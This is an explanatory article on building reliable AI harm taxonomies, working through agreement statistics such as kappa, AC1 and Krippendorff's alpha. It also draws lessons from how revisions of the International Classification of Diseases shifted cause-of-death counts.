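# Designing AI Harm Taxonomies That Stay Reliable as Systems Change

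## Harm taxonomies and how agreement between coders is measured

An AI harm taxonomy is a set of defined categories of harm that AI systems do to people, such as bodily injury, psychological harm, and loss of privacy or money. Researchers and public bodies use these taxonomies to sort reported incidents, count them and track the counts from year to year. Coders, who may be people or language models, do the sorting. The counts are useful only if different coders would sort the same incident the same way, but coders often disagree.

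In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a firearm, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded this as a harm to autonomy, reasoning that nobody was physically injured and that the student lost liberty. Coders reading the same news story could also defend other choices. One might well pick psychological harm, because being handcuffed by armed police is distressing, and another might count the handcuffing itself as physical harm.

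### Incidents, categories and codebooks

An AI incident is, loosely, an event in which an AI system has a part in causing harm, though definitions differ on whether near misses count. An incident record is a database's entry for that event. Jiao and colleagues, who studied 1,331 incidents involving children, gave each record a date, a source link or short summary, and several codes. The codes include harm categories, which describe what happened to somebody, and a failure mode, which describes how the system or its use went wrong. In the Baltimore case, the harm category is autonomy and the failure mode is poor reliability, because the detector misread an object. But the school also had no step for a person to confirm the alert before an armed response, and a coder could fairly call that the failure. Jiao and colleagues allow only the most proximal failure mode for each incident, so they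 mention the missing check but leave it out of the counts.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, also divide existing taxonomies into those that classify causes and those that classify harms. They see no conflict in a database using several at once, since causes and harms are answers to different questions. But they expect reasonable people to classify the same incident differently, because the categories overlap.

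The usual defense against this is a codebook of written definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and examples. A rule such as "No bodily injury, so not physical harm" would settle the Baltimore case for anyone who followed it. But even the people who write the rules can apply them inconsistently. Jiao and colleagues also coded the death of a fourteen-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. Their rule was to code the reported outcome, so they classified the case as physical harm, under loss of life. Later in the paper, they list it as a representative case of the psychological cluster.

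A slip like that matters little in one case, but across a database it can produce a false trend. Suppose that coders file 40 of a year's 200 incidents under psychological harm, and 20 wrongful detentions under autonomy. The next year brings the same mix of events, but a revised codebook now sends detentions to psychological harm. The count rises from 40 to 60, an increase of half, though only a definition has changed. Health statisticians measure such shifts with the comparability ratio, which is the new count divided by the old for the same cases (here 1.5). New staff with different habits, or a new language model doing the coding, can have the same effect even if the codebook stays the same. So can a change in the technology. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy built around AI methods before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents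 under "other".

Inter-coder reliability is the degree to which independent coders give the same codes to the same cases. Validity is whether a category captures something real that matches its name. If a codebook's rule were to file every incident at a school under autonomy, coders would agree almost perfectly, but the category would count incidents at schools rather than harms to autonomy. High reliability therefore can't establish validity, though low reliability does damage it. Krippendorff observes in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that unreliable data reduce the chance that an analysis will reach valid conclusions.

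For a fair test of reliability, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, require that coders work independently, using the same written instructions, on a random sample of the cases in question, and that other researchers could find similar coders. Jiao and colleagues tested two coders on 150 randomly chosen incidents before the pair discussed anything. Testing has to come before discussion because once coders have agreed on a consensus label, there is no disagreement left to measure.

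### Cohen's kappa on 100 incidents

Suppose two coders read the same 100 incident records and decide, for each, whether it involved psychological harm.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 10 | 12 |
| **First coder: no** | 8 | 70 |

They agree on 80 incidents, so raw agreement is 0.80. But they would also agree often without opening the records, because both say "no" most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, is meant to correct for this chance agreement.

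The first coder says yes to 22 incidents and the second to 18. If each kept to those rates but handed out the codes blindly, both would say yes with probability 0.22 × 0.18 = 0.04, and both would say no with probability 0.78 × 0.82 = 0.64. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.68. Kappa is then

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38

with the last figure worked from unrounded values. Blind coding would leave 32 points of agreement still to gain, and these coders gained 12 of them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than blind coding, and a negative value means worse.

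The coders' totals also differ, with 22 psychological harms for the first and 18 for the second. If the first had coded one year's incidents and the second the next year's, psychological harms would have appeared to fall by almost a fifth even if the two years' incidents were identical.

If the 80 agreements stay the same but the first coder says yes and the second says no in all 20 disagreements, the first coder now says yes 30 times and the second 10. That is a gross difference in how they understand the category, yet kappa rises to 0.41. One of Hayes and Krippendorff's main complaints is that systematic disagreement can inflate kappa, while coders who use the categories at similar rates get a lower score for it.

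### When a category is rare

Many harm categories are rare, and the choice of statistic matters far more when they are. For example, two coders might check 100 incidents for a rare harm. They agree that it is present in one incident and absent in 93, and each coder finds it in three others where the other coder does not.

| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 10 | 1 |
| Both no | 70 | 93 |
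| Split | 12 and 8 | 3 and 3 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Chance agreement, Cohen | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Chance agreement, Gwet | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

In the rare category, the choice of statistic determines whether agreement on the same 200 codes looks excellent or poor. Raw agreement has risen to 0.94, but kappa has dropped to 0.22. AC1, a coefficient that the statistician Kilem Gwet designed to overcome kappa's limitations, is about 0.94.

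The dispute is about what "chance" means. Cohen's calculation assumes that both coders label every incident blindly, at their usual rates. When each says no 96 percent of the time, chance agreement is 0.92. That leaves only eight points to gain, and six disagreements use up most of them. Gwet, in *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, objects that Cohen's product of rates is a probability of agreement only if the two coders' codes are independent. For coders who mostly agree, they aren't. The objection has some merit, because coders who both see no psychological harm in a report about a dented delivery robot have not agreed by luck.

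AC1 instead assumes that coders know the answer for some incidents and guess yes or no with equal probability for the rest. The data don't show which codes were guesses, so Gwet estimates the share of guessed incidents from how evenly the codes split between yes and no. With π as the average share of yes codes, the estimate is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 for an even split and near 0 for a lopsided one. A guess produces a match half the time, so chance agreement is half that estimate, or 2π(1 − π). For the rare category, where π is 0.04, chance agreement is 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.077, and AC1 = (0.94 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or about 0.94.

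Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, noticed that 2π(1 − π) is also the probability that two independent coders with the same yes rate will *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive, and it can be high even when the two sets of codes are unrelated. In their example, two coders each say yes to 90 percent of cases and disagree as often as those rates allow. Raw agreement is still 0.80, while AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

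If two coders each mark a rare harm in four of 100 incidents, but never in the same incident, raw agreement is 0.92, AC1 is 0.91 and kappa is −0.04. Both coders would report four cases, so comparing their totals would not reveal that they had found different ones.

For a harm taxonomy, I expect most readers to care about the yes codes because those end up in the chart. This favors using kappa to flag poor agreement between coders.

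A low kappa on a rare category does not prove that the coders were careless, though, because the sample may have held too few real cases to show how well they can code. The same problem occurs in psychiatry. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), four pairs of raters diagnosed schizoid personality disorder, and the raters in each pair agreed on 88 to 100 percent of patients. For one pair, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757. The simplest solution is to report the four cell counts. From "1, 93, 3 and 3" a reader can calculate either coefficient and see that both coders marked only one of the seven incidents that either of them marked.

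### Severity, several coders and several labels

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. That is reasonable for categories with no order, but on a severity scale, confusing "low" with "moderate" is a smaller mistake than confusing "low" with "severe". Weighted kappa builds this in. In the common quadratic version each disagreement counts as the square of the distance between the two ratings, so one step counts 1 and two steps count 4:

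weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap observed / average squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose two coders rate 100 incidents as low, moderate or severe. Each uses the three ratings 50, 30 and 20 times, and they agree on 70 incidents. Plain kappa is 0.52, no matter how far apart their ratings are on the other 30. Weighted kappa here uses the squared gap between ratings, measured in steps, which would average 1.22 if both coders assigned ratings at random at those rates. If all 30 disagreements are one step apart, the observed average is 0.30 and weighted kappa is 0.75. If ten of the 30 pair "low" with "severe", the observed average doubles to 0.60 and weighted kappa falls to 0.51.

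Squaring the distances between ratings is a choice, and it assumes that the steps between severity levels are equal in size. Whether the step from distress to injury equals the step from injury to death is a moral question that no formula can settle. Comparing one team's weighted kappa with another's plain kappa also makes no sense. Agreement on real severity ratings can be much lower than in the invented example. In MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers reached a quadratic weighted kappa of only 0.31 on harm severity.

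Both kinds of kappa, in their basic form, compare two coders. Incident databases may have five, with gaps where somebody skipped a record. Krippendorff's alpha, named for the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, copes with both. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is calculated by pairing the codes that different coders gave to the same incident. Expected disagreement is calculated by pairing codes at random from the whole pool, regardless of incident or coder. For the 100 incidents in the first table, observed disagreement is 0.20. The pool holds 200 codes, 40 yes and 160 no, so expected disagreement is 0.32. Alpha is 0.38 for these incidents and 0.22 for the rare category. Both values are practically the same as kappa, so switching to alpha doesn't solve the problem with rare categories. It does remove the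 other oddity, because when all 20 disagreements go in the same direction, kappa rises to 0.41 and alpha stays at 0.38.

With more than two coders, the calculation weights the pairs so that an incident with four codes counts as four codes, and it drops any incident that only one person coded. The distance between two codes can be all-or-nothing, or it can grow with the gap between them, as in weighted kappa. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four coders and twelve items, with seven codes missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the codes are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. To interpret a reported alpha, readers need to know which distance was used.

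Being able to choose the distance function also helps when an incident can carry several labels. The Baltimore case could reasonably be labeled both autonomy and psychological. If one coder records both labels and another records only autonomy, an all-or-nothing comparison counts this as complete disagreement, which seems harsh. Jaccard overlap is the number of labels the coders share divided by the number of distinct labels either of them used, here 1/2. One minus this overlap is a distance that can be used directly in alpha, and the R package *krippendorffsalpha* accepts user-defined distance functions.

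Four incidents are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Incident | First coder | Second coder | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | physical, psychological | physical | 0.5 |
| B | psychological | psychological | 1 |
| C | autonomy | autonomy, physical | 0.5 |
| D | physical | physical | 1 |

The label sets match exactly in half the incidents. Average overlap is 0.75, so the average distance is 0.25. Across all 28 possible pairs of these eight label sets, the average distance is 0.68, so alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.68 = 0.63. Average overlap alone has the same weakness as raw agreement, because if one label applies to nearly every incident, any two coders will overlap. None of the three summaries shows which labels the coders disagree on. Here they split over "psychological" in incident A and "physical" in incident C, but never over "autonomy". Treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question, with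 its own kappa or alpha, would show this.

### How high is high enough

The most popular scale for interpreting kappa comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called a kappa below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect. They wanted consistent words for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis, and they described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary". Researchers have used the labels to grade agreement ever since, sometimes for coefficients they were never meant for. Vach and Gerke object in particular to applying them to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. For the same set of diagnoses, the psychiatric pair's agreement is "moderate" by its kappa of 0.565 and "substantial"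 by its AC1 of 0.757.

Under Krippendorff's stricter convention, alpha should exceed 0.80 for firm conclusions, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues got 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. Landis and Koch would call both values "substantial", but by Krippendorff's standard the first supports only tentative conclusions and the second is the minimum for even those. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

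These thresholds are conventions too. The teaching text *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. Coding good enough to show that psychological harms far outnumber financial ones may be useless for detecting a 10 percent rise in either.

Whatever the threshold, a coefficient from a small sample is an imprecise estimate. The first table covers 100 incidents and has a kappa of 0.38, for which the usual large-sample formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.60. That range runs from "slight" to the top of "moderate". In the rare category, changing a single code can change kappa a lot. Kappa rises from 0.22 to 0.42 if one coder changes a no to a yes and so creates a second shared case, and it falls to −0.04 if a coder changes the only shared yes to a no. The MIT tracker's pilot used ten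 incidents, so where each incident had a single rating, changing one code could shift the share of exact matches by 0.10.

Hayes and Krippendorff use bootstrapping to get a confidence interval for alpha. They draw thousands of new samples from the existing pairs of codes, recompute alpha for each sample, and take the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results. In their example, five coders judged the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The same samples gave about a 1 percent chance that the true value was below 0.70 and about a 95 percent chance that it was below 0.80. Knowing the chance of missing a chosen standard is more useful than testing whether agreement is better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff dismiss that test as irrelevant, since agreement can be well above chance while the data are still too unreliable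 to use.

Measuring agreement on rare categories requires very large samples. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of that text-analysis software, gives a rule of thumb that each code should occur often enough to yield five agreements by chance. If both coders apply a label to 20 percent of incidents, that takes 125 incidents. At 4 percent it takes 3,125, more than twice as many as Jiao and colleagues collected. Their test sample had 150 incidents, and individual privacy harms, at 6 percent of their collection, would account for eight or nine of those. Dignity and psychological harm make up about two thirds of the collection, so the alpha of 0.73 is mostly evidence about agreement on those two categories.

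## How the International Classification of Diseases changes its categories

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the World Health Organization's system for classifying illnesses and causes of death. At least 120 countries use its tenth version, according to *ICD-11* (Harrison, Weber and colleagues, 2021). Its custodians have revised it eleven times since 1900 while trying to keep long-term trends measurable, partly by classifying the same deaths under the old and new versions and measuring how much the counts change. AI incident databases also need to keep trends measurable when their categories change, but they have much shorter histories and far fewer cases to test on.

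### From a list of deaths to ICD-11

The classification began as a list of causes of death. Jacques Bertillon, who ran the statistical office in Paris, presented it in 1893 to the International Statistical Institute, whose members wanted to compare deaths between countries that used different lists. The first international revision followed in 1900. Others came about once a decade, because the names of diseases and the theories behind them kept changing. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) shows that each of the first eight revisions was used in the United States for between nine and eleven years.

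The sixth revision, in 1948, was the first major break from earlier versions. The World Health Organization (WHO), founded that year, took over the list and extended it from deaths to illness, so hospitals could use it too. The sixth revision also had a few pages of rules for choosing one cause of death when a certificate names several. By the tenth revision, those rules filled a whole volume.

In Part I of a death certificate, the doctor lists the chain of conditions that led to death, with the final one at the top and the one that started it at the bottom. Part II is for conditions that contributed but were not in the chain. Official statistics count each death once, under the underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that started the chain. This is usually on the bottom line of Part I, but some doctors write the chain upside down and others write one that makes no medical sense,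 so coders need rules for picking a different line. Some of the largest shifts in death statistics between ICD versions came from changes to these rules, even where the disease categories stayed much the same.

Demand for more detail drove much of the ICD's later growth. ICD-9 had about 5,000 categories for causes of death. ICD-10 had about 8,000, and it put a letter at the front of each code to make room for the additional categories. WHO's member states endorsed ICD-10 in 1990, but the United States did not start coding deaths with it until 1999, after a team of epidemiologists, programmers and classification specialists had spent seven years preparing. By then the country had used ICD-9 for twenty years.

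Harrison and colleagues give two reasons for the eleventh revision. Medical knowledge had changed more than updates to ICD-10 could accommodate, and ICD-10 dated from the age of printed volumes, so it was awkward to build into software and its translations and national versions had come to differ in meaning. WHO began the revision in 2007, the World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2019, and it took effect on January 1, 2022. Harb, Sinno and colleagues (2026), in *Transitioning health data systems from International Classification of Diseases 10*, report that 72 countries had started implementing ICD-11 by May 2024, but only 14 had begun to collect or report data with it.

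### Making room for new diseases between revisions

New diseases can appear between revisions of the ICD, and the simplest provision for them is the residual category, which is labelled either "other specified" or "unspecified". Coders use "other specified" when the record is precise but no other category fits it, and "unspecified" when the record is too vague to place. The distinction is worth copying because the remedies differ. If "other specified" keeps growing, the classification probably needs a new category, whereas steady growth in "unspecified" means that the records need more detail.

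In *Coding Diagnoses from the Electronic Death Certificate with the 11th Revision* (2024), Stausberg and Vogel coded 433 differently worded diagnoses from 200 German death certificates under ICD-11. "Unspecified" categories made up 45.7 percent of the ICD-11 main codes, compared with 31.3 percent of the ICD-10 codes already attached to the certificates. "Other specified" categories made up 10.9 percent, compared with 4.6 percent. The comparison is rough because the ICD-11 figures count each wording once, while the ICD-10 figures count every entry, including repeats. Still, one would expect a difference in this direction, because a record detailed enough for a coarse category may be too vague for a fine one.

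Residual categories are also unstable over time. "Other specified" holds conditions that the neighboring categories don't cover. When WHO adds a neighboring category, the contents of "other specified" can change even though its name and definition stay the same.

WHO also issues yearly updates, which the Dutch statistical office has applied to its ICD-10 coding since 2013. Harrison and colleagues explain that ICD-10's structure and the need for continuity limited what these updates could change. Changes that didn't fit within these limits went onto a growing list for the eleventh revision.

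Reserve codes help when a new disease appears. ICD-9 had no category for AIDS, and American statisticians added codes 042 to 044 on their own in 1987. In ICD-10, WHO keeps a block of codes beginning with U free for new diseases. In 2020 it used two for COVID-19, U07.1 for confirmed cases and U07.2 for suspected ones. Separate codes let later users decide whether to count suspected cases. In the Netherlands, suspected cases were 8.4 percent of the COVID-19 diagnoses on death certificates.

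Once COVID-19 had a code, coders still needed a rule for which deaths to count under it. Most people who died with COVID-19 also had other diseases, and in April 2020 WHO issued a special instruction to attribute a death to COVID-19 unless there was a clear alternative, such as an accident, and not to attribute it to an existing disease such as cancer. In *COVID-19 as cause of death*, Harteloh (2025) measured the instruction's effect by recoding 51,288 Dutch death certificates from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned COVID-19. Under the special instruction, COVID-19 was the underlying cause in 94 percent of them. It was at the start of the chain of causes in Part I of the certificate in 76 percent. When Harteloh also applied ICD-10's ordinary rule for conditions that follow from another disease, the share fell to 49 percent.

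Harteloh concludes that WHO should avoid exceptions like this one, because they make COVID-19 deaths hard to compare with other deaths. But the 49 percent figure depends on treating COVID-19 like pneumonia, which is not counted as the underlying cause when Part II of the certificate lists a disease such as dementia or diabetes. ICD-10 already exempts influenza from that treatment, and influenza seems at least as good a model for a new respiratory virus. WHO also had a different purpose, which was to track an epidemic. Still, the same certificates yield 48,042 COVID-19 deaths under WHO's rule and 25,173 when COVID-19 is treated like pneumonia. An AI incident database that adds a category for a new kind of harm would therefore need to publish a counting rule with it, especially for incidents with several causes.

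### Coding the same deaths under ICD-9 and ICD-10

Double coding, also called bridge coding, classifies the same records under both the old and new versions to measure how much a revision changes the counts. Anderson and colleagues did this for the American switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10.

Anderson and colleagues started with the 2,314,690 deaths of US residents in 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes. They ran the death certificates through new software that gave each condition an ICD-10 code and applied the ICD-10 rules to select the underlying cause. The software rejected about a fifth of the records, either because it did not recognize the wording or because the case needed careful examination, and staff had time to code only 13,703 of these by hand. They also left out about 40,000 records for which the cause in the software was outdated or missing. That left 1,852,671 deaths, 80 percent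 of the total, with both an ICD-9 and an ICD-10 code. The sample was not random, and they call their results preliminary.

Next, Anderson and colleagues had to make the categories match, because published statistics under ICD-9 used a list of 72 causes and the new list had 113. For example, the old list counted accidents together with adverse effects of medical care, which the new list separated. Dividing the new accident count by the old one would have mixed the effect of the revision with the effect of a different list. They therefore worked out which ICD-9 codes corresponded to each of the 113 new causes and counted deaths under both revisions using the new list.

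They then calculated the comparability ratio for each cause. The sample had 17,791 deaths from septicemia (blood poisoning) under ICD-9 and 21,258 under ICD-10, so the ratio is 21,258 / 17,791 = 1.1949. Finally, they checked which causes the deaths had moved from and to, and matched those moves to changes in categories and rules. The table shows some of the largest shifts, along with lung cancer, where the net change was small.

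| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benign tumors and tumors of uncertain behavior | 1.6744 | A group of bone marrow disorders moved here, mostly from blood diseases |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | Coders now include "Alzheimer's-type dementia" |
| Nephritis and related kidney disease | 1.2320 | End-stage kidney disease moved here from an unspecified category |
| Septicemia | 1.1949 | Coders now choose it over pneumonia, and septic shock moved here from symptoms |
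| Lung cancer | 0.9837 | Coders now often assume that the cancer spread to the lung from elsewhere |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Coders now treat pneumonia as the result of many more diseases |
| Syphilis | 0.6364 | Cases lasting a year or more now count as late effects, under another code |
| Chronic and unspecified bronchitis | 0.3935 | Bronchitis with obstructive lung disease moved to a new code |

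Pneumonia is often the last stage of another illness. Under both ICD-9 and ICD-10, if the selected cause of death is obviously a direct consequence of another condition on the certificate, coders should choose that other condition instead. ICD-10 greatly lengthened the list of conditions that count as direct causes of pneumonia under this rule. As a result, deaths moved from pneumonia to heart disease, stroke, cancer, chronic lung disease and septicemia without any change in what doctors wrote on certificates.

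The change for lung cancer also came from a rule. ICD-10 added the lung to the list of places where cancers commonly spread. If a death certificate has colon cancer on the top line and lung cancer below it, an ICD-10 coder assumes that the cancer began in the colon. Under ICD-9, the coder would normally have chosen lung cancer as the underlying cause of death because it was on the lower line.

For Alzheimer's disease, the change was mainly in which wordings counted. ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis, and coders classified phrases such as "Alzheimer's dementia" as presenile dementia. ICD-10 accepts any mention of Alzheimer's. This added more than 10,000 deaths to the category and moved it from outside the ten leading causes of death in 1996 to eighth place, while chronic liver disease dropped out of the top ten.

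To correct a trend, an analyst multiplies the old count by the ratio. In 1998, the last year of ICD-9, the United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia. The preliminary count for 1999 was 63,686, an apparent fall of 30.7 percent. Multiplying the 1998 count by 0.6982 gives 64,144, so on a comparable basis deaths fell by only 0.7 percent. Without the double coding, analysts could have mistaken the effect of the new rule for a real decline in deaths.

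The ratios also reflect errors and decisions made in implementing ICD-10. Errors in the software's decision tables account for part of the fall in tuberculosis and viral hepatitis, and for most of a 9 percent fall in bacterial sepsis of newborns. For motor vehicle accidents, the first ratio was 0.8527, because ICD-10 required the certificate to make clear that the vehicle had a motor. American officials then decided that if an accident happened on a highway or road, that was enough evidence of a motor, which raised the ratio to 0.9754. Anderson and colleagues warn that some states may have released data without this correction. Anyone using those data would need the first ratio.

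### Where a single ratio misleads

A comparability ratio measures only the net change. If 300 of 1,000 deaths leave a category and 300 others enter it, the ratio is exactly 1, but only 700 of the 1,300 deaths that fall in the category under either version fall in it under both. The ratio for all cancers together was 1.0068. Many deaths moved into this group from pneumonia, while others moved out to HIV because ICD-10 allows coders to attribute any cancer to HIV. Nearly all the individual cancer categories also gained some deaths and lost others.

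When used to measure reliability, coders' totals have the same weakness and a similar remedy. Harteloh reports both the ratio and the share of certificates that the two sets of rules treat alike. For COVID-19, the ratio was 1.91 and the share was 55 percent. A full table of old codes against new ones would be better still, since it would show where every case went.

A national ratio can also be wrong for part of the population. Anderson and colleagues advise caution in applying theirs to a particular age group, race, sex or state, because the combinations of diseases on death certificates differ between groups, even though the coding rules are the same for nearly everyone. Suppose that ICD-9 coders put 1,000 deaths under pneumonia, 800 of them among people over 75 and 200 among younger adults. Older people more often have another serious disease on the certificate, so ICD-10 coders keep only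 520 of the 800 under pneumonia, but 180 of the 200. The overall ratio is 0.70. An analyst who applies it to the younger group expects 140 deaths, finds 180, and wrongly reports a 29 percent rise. A ratio calculated mostly on chatbot incidents could be wrong for car crashes in the same way.

Ratios also go out of date. Between 1996 and 1998, American deaths coded as presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672, while deaths coded as Alzheimer's disease rose by only about 1,300. ICD-10 classifies nearly all presenile dementia deaths as Alzheimer's disease, so the Alzheimer's ratio grew as well. It was 1.55 on 1996 data. Anderson and colleagues estimate that it was at least 1.69 on 1998 data and could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 on 1999 data, so the 1996 ratio was far too small within three years. Where the mix of incidents changes faster, it would be safer to double-code cases from the last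 months before a switch.

### How often coders agree under ICD-10

Coders disagree even when the rules stay the same. In *Reliability of coding causes of death with ICD-10 in Germany* (2009), Winkler, Ott and Becher had two official coding offices classify the same 372 death certificates. The offices agreed on the broad group, such as cancers or circulatory diseases, for 78.2 percent of the deaths (kappa 0.69), on the three-character code for 56 percent, and on the four-character code for 46 percent. Agreement was no worse in the first years of ICD-10 than in later ones, so unfamiliarity does not explain the disagreement.

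One death certificate listed breathing failure as the immediate cause of death and heart failure as the condition behind it. Under "underlying disease", the doctor had written both chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and metastatic prostate cancer. One office chose the cancer and the other chose the lung disease. Winkler and colleagues thought the cancer might be correct, but they couldn't be sure without the patient's full history. More training would not have helped much, because the certificate lacked the information needed to decide. News reports of AI incidents must often be incomplete in the same way.

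The two offices' totals agreed much better than their individual codes. One office counted 153 deaths from circulatory diseases and the other 158, but only 126 deaths were in both counts. Winkler and colleagues infer that the totals are good enough for dividing health budgets between broad groups of diseases. That seems reasonable for circulatory diseases, where errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. It is less safe for cancer, to which one office attributed 128 deaths and the other 117.

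Similar figures come from other countries. Antini, Rajs and colleagues compared how a Chilean coder and an American coder classified Chilean death certificates for people aged 60 and over, and found 76.4 percent agreement across all causes.

### Finer codes and code combinations in ICD-11

ICD-11 allows much more detail, much of it from combining codes. The coder picks a stem code, which names the condition, and can then attach further codes for details such as cause, severity or side of the body. For example, the coder records cancer of the left breast with a stem code for breast cancer and an extension code for "left". Some stem codes require an additional code.

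*Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest trial of this system, which took place in China. Hospital coders took a two-day online course and then an exam with 25 cases to code. The exam had 685 participants from 58 hospitals. To measure agreement, the researchers randomly chose one participant from each hospital, since coders at the same hospital might have worked together or learned the same habits. Krippendorff's alpha for these 58 coders was 0.792, just short of the 0.80 that Krippendorff recommends as the minimum for firm conclusions.

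The confidence interval, from 0.788 to 0.796, is narrow because 58 coders produce more than 41,000 pairs of codes on 25 cases. It does not include the variation that would come from the trainers picking 25 different cases. The cases were also short written summaries, and the hospitals were among the best equipped in their regions. Zhang and colleagues expect that results with real patient records could differ.

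Alpha was 0.852 for the seven cases that needed only a single code and 0.761 for the 18 that needed a combination. The accuracy figures suggest that most of this difference came from the additional codes, not from the diseases being harder to classify. Coders chose the right stem code in 93.7 percent of answers to the single-code cases and 91.6 percent of answers to the combination cases. When Zhang and colleagues required the whole answer to be right, accuracy was 91.4 percent for the single-code cases and 79.1 percent for the combination cases.

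Two thirds of the errors in additional codes were omissions. In a case of mild dementia caused by late-onset Alzheimer's disease, 31 percent of the coders left out the required code for Alzheimer's. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the search tool contributed to such omissions, because coders who found an exact match for a phrase may have assumed they were done. Accuracy was only 51.7 percent for a case of hearing loss from an antibiotic, where coders had to link codes for the harm, its cause and how it came about.

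*Field testing a new ICD coding system* (Eastwood, Southern and colleagues, 2022) used complete hospital charts from Canada. Six professional coders received 20 hours of classes and 40 hours of practice on a draft of ICD-11. Two coders then classified the same charts. After 40 charts, kappa for the main condition was only 0.50. The team discussed the differences, consulted experts and continued training, and after 60 charts kappa had reached 0.88. This is an encouraging result for training, but it covers only the main condition in each chart and only parent codes, the broadest level, such as "myocardial infarction" without its type. Eastwood and colleagues chose that level to reach even moderate agreement.

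They then recoded 2,896 charts and compared 2,018 main conditions with the earlier codes from the Canadian version of ICD-10. They counted 86.3 percent as matches (69.5 percent complete and 16.8 percent partial). Some of the partial matches are generous, such as one that pairs "other specified gastritis" with an infection by a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. Different people coded the two versions, so the mismatches reflect both changes in the classification and ordinary disagreement between coders.

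The German death certificates often lacked detail that ICD-11 requires. ICD-11 required added detail for 83 of the 433 diagnoses, but the wording contained the necessary information for only six. For a little over half of the affected entries, the coder could find a possible cause elsewhere on the same certificate. Only one expert coded the certificates, so they provide no evidence on agreement between coders.

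Finer codes reduce agreement between coders, and some of this loss is unavoidable. Two coders who agree on a four-character code also agree on its broad group, but coders who agree on the group may still choose different codes within it. Zhang and colleagues quote an earlier ICD-11 trial by Eisele in which alpha was 0.672 for four-character codes and only 0.251 for complete codes. Detail that few coders apply consistently is of little use for tracking trends, though it may still help someone looking for a particular case.

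This drawback is tolerable if the broad categories remain usable on their own. WHO designed ICD-11 so that a single stem code is enough for basic statistics. For heart attacks, it kept a stem code with the same name and scope as in ICD-10, so the long-term trend should remain comparable. It replaced the subdivisions under that code, which were based on the affected part of the heart muscle, with ones based on the electrocardiogram. The affected part is now an optional extension code. An AI taxonomy could likewise keep "psychological harm" fixed for years and revise its subdivisions as new products appear.

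### Lebanon's two pictures of the same deaths

Harb and colleagues compared ICD-10 and ICD-11 on 21,938 hospital deaths in Lebanon in 2022. Under ICD-10, there were 3.4 deaths from noncommunicable diseases, such as cancer and heart disease, for every death from communicable diseases or maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions. Under ICD-11, there were 2.3. Both ratios describe the same deaths, but a health minister who saw only the ratios might conclude that infections had become far more important.

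Deaths in the communicable group hardly changed, going from 4,084 to 3,982, while deaths from noncommunicable diseases fell from 14,039 to 9,059. Deaths from ill-defined causes rose from 2,781 to 7,347, or from 12.7 to 33.5 percent of the total. The ratio fell because thousands of deaths had moved from the noncommunicable group to the ill-defined one.

Harb and colleagues find the change "perplexing", but their tables explain a good part of it. Under ICD-10, the underlying cause in about 3,500 deaths was "cardiac arrest, unspecified", which means little more than that the heart stopped. ICD-11 moved this phrase from the chapter on circulatory diseases to the chapter on symptoms. That move could account for most of the fall of 4,054 in cardiovascular deaths. The certificates were about equally vague under both versions, as the share of vague codes across all chapters rose only from 44.4 to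 47.4 percent.

Even though the total for communicable diseases barely changed, the counts within it changed a lot. Deaths attributed to infectious and parasitic diseases fell from 1,200 to 410, while those attributed to respiratory infections rose from 2,003 to 2,726. Within this second group, COVID-19 deaths rose from 1,099 to 1,885, although the doctors' descriptions were the same.

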